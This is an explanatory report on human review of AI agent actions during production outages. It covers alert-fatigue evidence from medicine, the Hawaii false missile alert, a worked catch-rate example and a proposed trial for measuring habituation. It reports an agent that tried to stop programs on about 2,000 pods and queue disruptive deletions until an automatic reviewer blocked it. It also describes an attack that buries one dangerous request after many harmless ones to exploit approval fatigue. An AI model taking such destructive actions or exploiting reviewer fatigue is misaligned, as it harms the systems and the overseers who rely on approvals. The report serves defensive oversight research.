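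Another engineer, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, normally relies on automatic review but checks each of the agent's actions himself when it works on production infrastructure. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. He checks actions one by one only during sensitive work, so he has had less chance to get used to the checks and has more reason to look closely.

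## Whether engineers habituate when approving agent actions during incidents

Engineers who check an agent's actions on live systems, as Kunsman does, may eventually stop reading the prompts too. No published study appears to have followed engineers as they approve an agent's repairs over weeks or months. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that manage networks and other computer systems, notes that the observations it discusses do not measure review fatigue over sustained use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that users who habituate to confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. Their statements concern agents in general and do not address outages.

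D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, had a suitable setting for studying whether engineers habituate. Eight on-call engineers at Amazon worked with an agent for 17 weeks, during which 232 incident tickets arrived. For each ticket, the agent looked up the team's written repair procedures and posted an assessment, usually within about half a minute, and the engineers decided what to do. D'Antonio and Xie measured how long tickets stayed open and how the procedures changed, but not whether the engineers read the assessments less closely by the end. The best available evidence therefore comes from other professionals who see repeated prompts, and from comparing outages with the settings that researchers have studied.

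### Doctors and repeated computer alerts

Doctors have worked with repeated prompts for much longer than engineers have worked with agents. Their patient-record software shows reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and alerts about drugs that may interact. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. They compared two explanations for ignored alerts, overload and "desensitization", their word for responding less to the same alert over time. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders. They accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts, a rate with little room to fall, so the reminders are better evidence about desensitization.

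Clinicians with more appointments per year accepted about the same share of reminders as those with fewer. This is weak evidence about outages, because a doctor with a heavy caseload may still be unhurried when a reminder appears, and the records did not cover time pressure or interruptions.

The acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per appointment (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 40), and 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The analysis mostly compares clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had different patients. It therefore may not show that individual clinicians "became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them", as Ancker and colleagues write.

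Clinicians can also have a good reason to ignore repeated reminders for the same patient. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test learns nothing from the second reminder. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88 percent of the later ones for that patient, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted the first. They had seen the reminder before in both cases, so exposure alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Their opinion of the reminder, or of the patient's needs, is a more likely cause.

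Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six newly introduced reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The researchers suspect that many of these patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, and they conclude that the data do not support desensitization. However, they used monthly averages, which would miss a decline over the first few displays. The clinicians also received more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same software, so they may have habituated to the format before any of the six appeared.

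*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) timed every response to a new alert at a Singapore hospital, which made it possible to detect faster changes. The alert asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, and it looked different from the other alerts in the system. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond at their first exposure and 2.4 seconds at their sixtieth. They dismissed 91 percent of the 66,049 alerts.

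This is good evidence that professionals speed up, but they may not have missed anything. The warning about infection was the same every time, so a doctor who knew it had no reason to read it again. A dismissed alert also returned whenever the doctor reopened that patient's record, so many later displays concerned a patient the doctor had already considered. The last figure includes only doctors who saw at least 60 alerts, and the average was 57.

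Wang and colleagues attribute the dismissals partly to habit. They calculated each doctor's habit strength with the formula H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (a(t) − H(t)), where a(t) is 1 if the doctor dismissed alert t and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise habit strength from 0 to 0.65. Doctors with higher values were more likely to dismiss the next alert. But the formula is a running average of past dismissals, so it can't separate habit from sound judgment. A doctor who correctly dismissed the same alert ten times for one patient would also get 0.65.

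Adherence did fall in another study, which tested alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial (Embi and Leonard, 2012, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*). Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. Habituation may have caused this, although doctors could also have referred their most suitable patients first.

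### How outages differ from the settings studied

Unlike many medical alerts, the prompts an engineer sees during an incident concern the task she is already doing. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. A proposal to restart a failing service is harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

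The number of prompts an on-call engineer sees depends mainly on how her team configures the agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for one of Amazon's coding products. Only 3.1 percent of its actions do anything other than read data. If only those needed approval, an investigation with 100 actions would produce about three prompts, which is hardly enough for habituation. If every action needed approval, she would see 100, which could be enough.

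The spacing between incidents should reduce habituation. The team that D'Antonio and Xie studied received about 14 tickets a week, and its engineers took week-long turns on call. With one approval per ticket, an engineer would see about 14 prompts and then have seven weeks to recover. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks to keep them alert, and on-call schedules already do this to some extent. But prompts within an incident may arrive minutes apart, which should make engineers' response to them weaken faster, though perhaps for less time.

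Similarly worded prompts should increase habituation, as they probably do for coding agents. The problem may be worse during outages, because an agent may propose the same repair for one server after another, with only the server's name changing.

Most of an agent's requests are probably safe, which encourages engineers to approve quickly, both from habituation and from justified trust. Bad requests may be more common during an outage than in ordinary programming, because the system is behaving unusually and the agent may have misdiagnosed the fault. Nobody knows how much more common, so it is unclear whether the share of safe requests would make engineers approve faster or slower than participants in the coding studies.

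Higher stakes should slow habituation, as the bonus did for the participants of Busse and colleagues. The stakes of agent actions can be very high. In a session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have disrupted AI training on hundreds of processors. The company's automatic reviewer blocked these actions. But refusing an action during an outage leaves customers without the service while the engineer looks for another repair. In the experiments on warnings, people could usually refuse without serious consequences. High stakes may therefore make engineers read more carefully but also make them more willing to approve something doubtful.

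Expertise should help engineers recognise a dangerous request when they read it, but it may not keep them reading the requests. In the Singapore hospital, interns and senior specialists showed a similar pattern of quick dismissals.

Time pressure should lower attention from the first prompt onwards, which isn't habituation. Whether it also speeds up habituation is unknown.

An engineer's attention will probably decline during a long incident with dozens of nearly identical prompts. A decline is much less likely when the engineer makes one decision per ticket and is on call every eighth week. Some specialists would avoid the problem by giving agents read-only access during incidents. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs argues that any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

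### An outage with 80 prompts

Suppose that an agent asks for 80 approvals during one long outage, and that one of these requests is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also that the engineer catches dangerous requests at the rates of Anthropic's testers, 17 percent for the first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards. Her overall chance of catching it is then:

(50 × 0.17 + 30 × 0.05) / 80 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent

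In 1,000 such outages, engineers would stop 125 dangerous actions. If their attention did not decline after the fiftieth prompt, they would stop 170 and still approve 830. Preventing that decline would therefore help much less than raising the catch rate at the start.

Habituation may still be important, because the 17 percent may already reflect attention lost to earlier dialogs. The decline may also be gradual. If the catch rate fell in a straight line from 17 percent at the first prompt to 5 percent at the fiftieth, and then stayed there, the overall figure would be about 9 percent.

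The assumption that the dangerous request is equally likely at any point is doubtful too. Agents usually investigate before they repair, so if the prompts include requests to read data, the risky ones will tend to come late. An attacker might also choose when the dangerous request appears. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. In this example, an attacker who made the agent send 50 harmless requests first would reduce the engineer's chance of catching the dangerous one to 5 percent.

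The testers' rates are also a weak guide to engineers. An engineer knows her systems and will have to deal with the damage, so she might catch far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But she might also catch fewer, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while the danger of a command during an outage often depends on circumstances. For example, restarting a database server is routine if a second copy of the data is available but may be disastrous otherwise. If an engineer caught 70 percent of dangerous requests at first and 40 percent after 50 prompts, her overall rate would be 59 percent, and preventing the later decline would add 11 percentage points instead of 4.5. The size of the problem and the value of preventing the decline both depend on these rates, which nobody has measured for engineers.

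Eighty prompts is also an extreme number. Somarouthu's agent would have to take about 2,600 actions to produce 80 requests that do more than read data.

At this volume, varying the appearance of the prompts would soon stop helping. The three-week app-store experiment spread 16 designs over an average of 71 warnings per person. In the 80-prompt outage, 16 designs shown in rotation would each appear five times in one night. After the sixteenth prompt, the engineer would see only designs she had already seen, with no night's rest to restore her response. She might also recognise all 16 at the start of the next outage.

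### When the person believes the action is right

Restoring an engineer's attention would not help if she read the prompt carefully but misunderstood the situation. This happened at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency on 13 January 2018. A supervisor began a missile drill by playing a recorded message over the phone. According to KALW (2018), the recording included both "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise" and "This is not a drill". An officer thought the attack was real and prepared a public alert. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes. At 8:07 a.m., people across Hawaii received a message telling them to take shelter from a ballistic missile. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system.

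The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not been able to interview the officer when it presented its first findings that January. It released its final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), in April. Passages quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* state that the officer believed the threat was real. The report identified the main human error as a failure to hear or properly understand that the exercise was a test.

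A confirmation prompt can catch a slip, such as clicking the wrong menu item. But the officer had chosen the intended item, and someone who believes a missile is coming will answer yes however carefully they read the question. A new colour, a delay or a line to retype would have drawn attention to the prompt without telling the officer that no missile was coming.

An AI agent can lead an engineer into the same kind of mistake by giving her a wrong diagnosis. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) reports from his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic that language models are excellent at searching logs but still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. Suppose that errors begin just after a new release, but the real cause is a network fault at a supplier. The agent proposes undoing the release, and the engineer reads every word of the prompt and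 approves because the timing fits. To help her, the prompt would have to show evidence against the diagnosis, such as identical errors on servers still running the old release. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* similarly recommends that approval requests show failed checks and uncertainty.

A second person can also supply the missing fact. According to a statement on the Hawaii inquiry published by the Senate Commerce Committee, requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one employee believed the attack was real. The others had heard the word "exercise" for themselves. A second engineer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent information and may well make the same mistake as the first.

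An engineer may approve a harmful action because they were misled or because they didn't read the prompt. Both look the same in a log of clicks, so a count of harmful approvals would overstate habituation. Asking engineers shortly afterwards what they approved would help separate the two, since someone who was misled can usually describe the request and explain why it seemed right.

### How to measure habituation during incidents

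A team could start by looking for signs of habituation in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that fail to rise as the agent's actions become more complex. Both patterns are worth investigating, but the catheter alert shows that people may answer faster because they already know the text. The team would also need to time each review from when the engineer opens the prompt. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between an agent's submission and a person's review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even though reviewers commented less, probably because most of that time was spent waiting in a queue.

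Researchers also can't use records to separate the effect of repeated prompts from other changes over the same months, such as changes in the agent, the software and the kinds of faults. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a way to separate these effects in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They write mainly about doctors who receive recommendations from an algorithm, and they found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools considered whether people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

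They define the habituation effect at a given time as the outcome for people who have had the tool for every decision so far, minus the outcome if the same people were using it for the first time at that moment. In simplified notation:

Δ(t) = average of [Y(t) after continuous exposure − Y(t) at first exposure]

Y(t) is the outcome of the decision made at time t. This definition is broader than one that treats habituation as a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, because it includes any change that repeated use causes, such as tiredness, justified trust or a better understanding of the tool.

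In the following invented example, the outcome is the share of incidents that engineers resolve without making a harmful change.

| | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without the agent | 82% | 80% |
| Engineers using the agent for the first time | 90% | 86% |
| Engineers using the agent since week 1 | – | 74% |

The habituation effect in week 12 is 74 − 86, or −12 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate it at 74 − 90, or −16 points. The 4-point difference arises because engineers new to the agent in week 12 also do worse than those who were new in week 1, possibly because the faults have become harder.

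Wang and Baiocchi also define an immediate effect, which compares first use with no use, and a global effect, which compares continuous use with no use. In week 12 the immediate effect is +6 points and the global effect is −6, the sum of +6 and −12. The agent helps a newcomer, but engineers who have used it for 12 weeks do worse than they would have without it. A trial that measured only the global effect might lead the team to abandon an agent that would be useful if the engineers kept reading its prompts.

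To measure habituation, researchers would randomly assign engineers different dates to start using the agent. In week 12, they could then compare engineers who are just starting with those who have used the agent for 11 weeks. Both groups would face the same kinds of faults and the same version of the agent, and their start dates would have been assigned at random, so any difference beyond chance would come from earlier use. If everyone started in week 1, nobody would be new to the agent in week 12, and researchers could not separate the effect of seeing more prompts from the effect of other changes over those weeks.

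Randomly switching the agent on or off for each incident would not work as well, because every engineer would soon have had some practice and almost nobody would be either a first-time or a continuous user.

In Wang and Baiocchi's full design, a "stepped double wedge", some people also lose the tool at staggered dates. Comparing them with people who never had it shows whether they now make worse decisions on their own, which would be evidence of lost skill. The staggered starts alone are enough to measure the habituation effect.

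Such a trial would need roughly 170 incidents in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point drop like the one in the example, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. It would need more if the same engineers handled several incidents, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The Amazon team had about 14 tickets a week, so researchers would have to combine results from many teams or many weeks.

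Engineers on the same team also talk to each other. If experienced users tell a newcomer that the agent is always right, she doesn't start fresh when she first uses it. Wang and Baiocchi assume in their calculations that people don't influence each other in this way, and suggest assigning whole groups when people do. Here, everyone on a team would start on the same date.

They also assume that the tool stays the same, but companies update AI agents often. An update would reach new and experienced users at the same time, which keeps the comparison fair, but the experienced users would have formed their expectations with the old version.

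Serious mistakes are rare, so researchers might prefer to plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did. They should do this in drills that everyone can recognise as drills. Even a harmless decoy could delay the repair in a real outage, and the Hawaii drill shows how badly people can misread an exercise.

Researchers could separate habituation in the narrower sense from justified trust by showing the planted request in an unfamiliar design to half of the new users and half of the experienced ones. If experienced engineers had stopped noticing the familiar box, the new design should increase refusals more among them than among new users. It should make little difference if they approved because they had learned to trust the agent.
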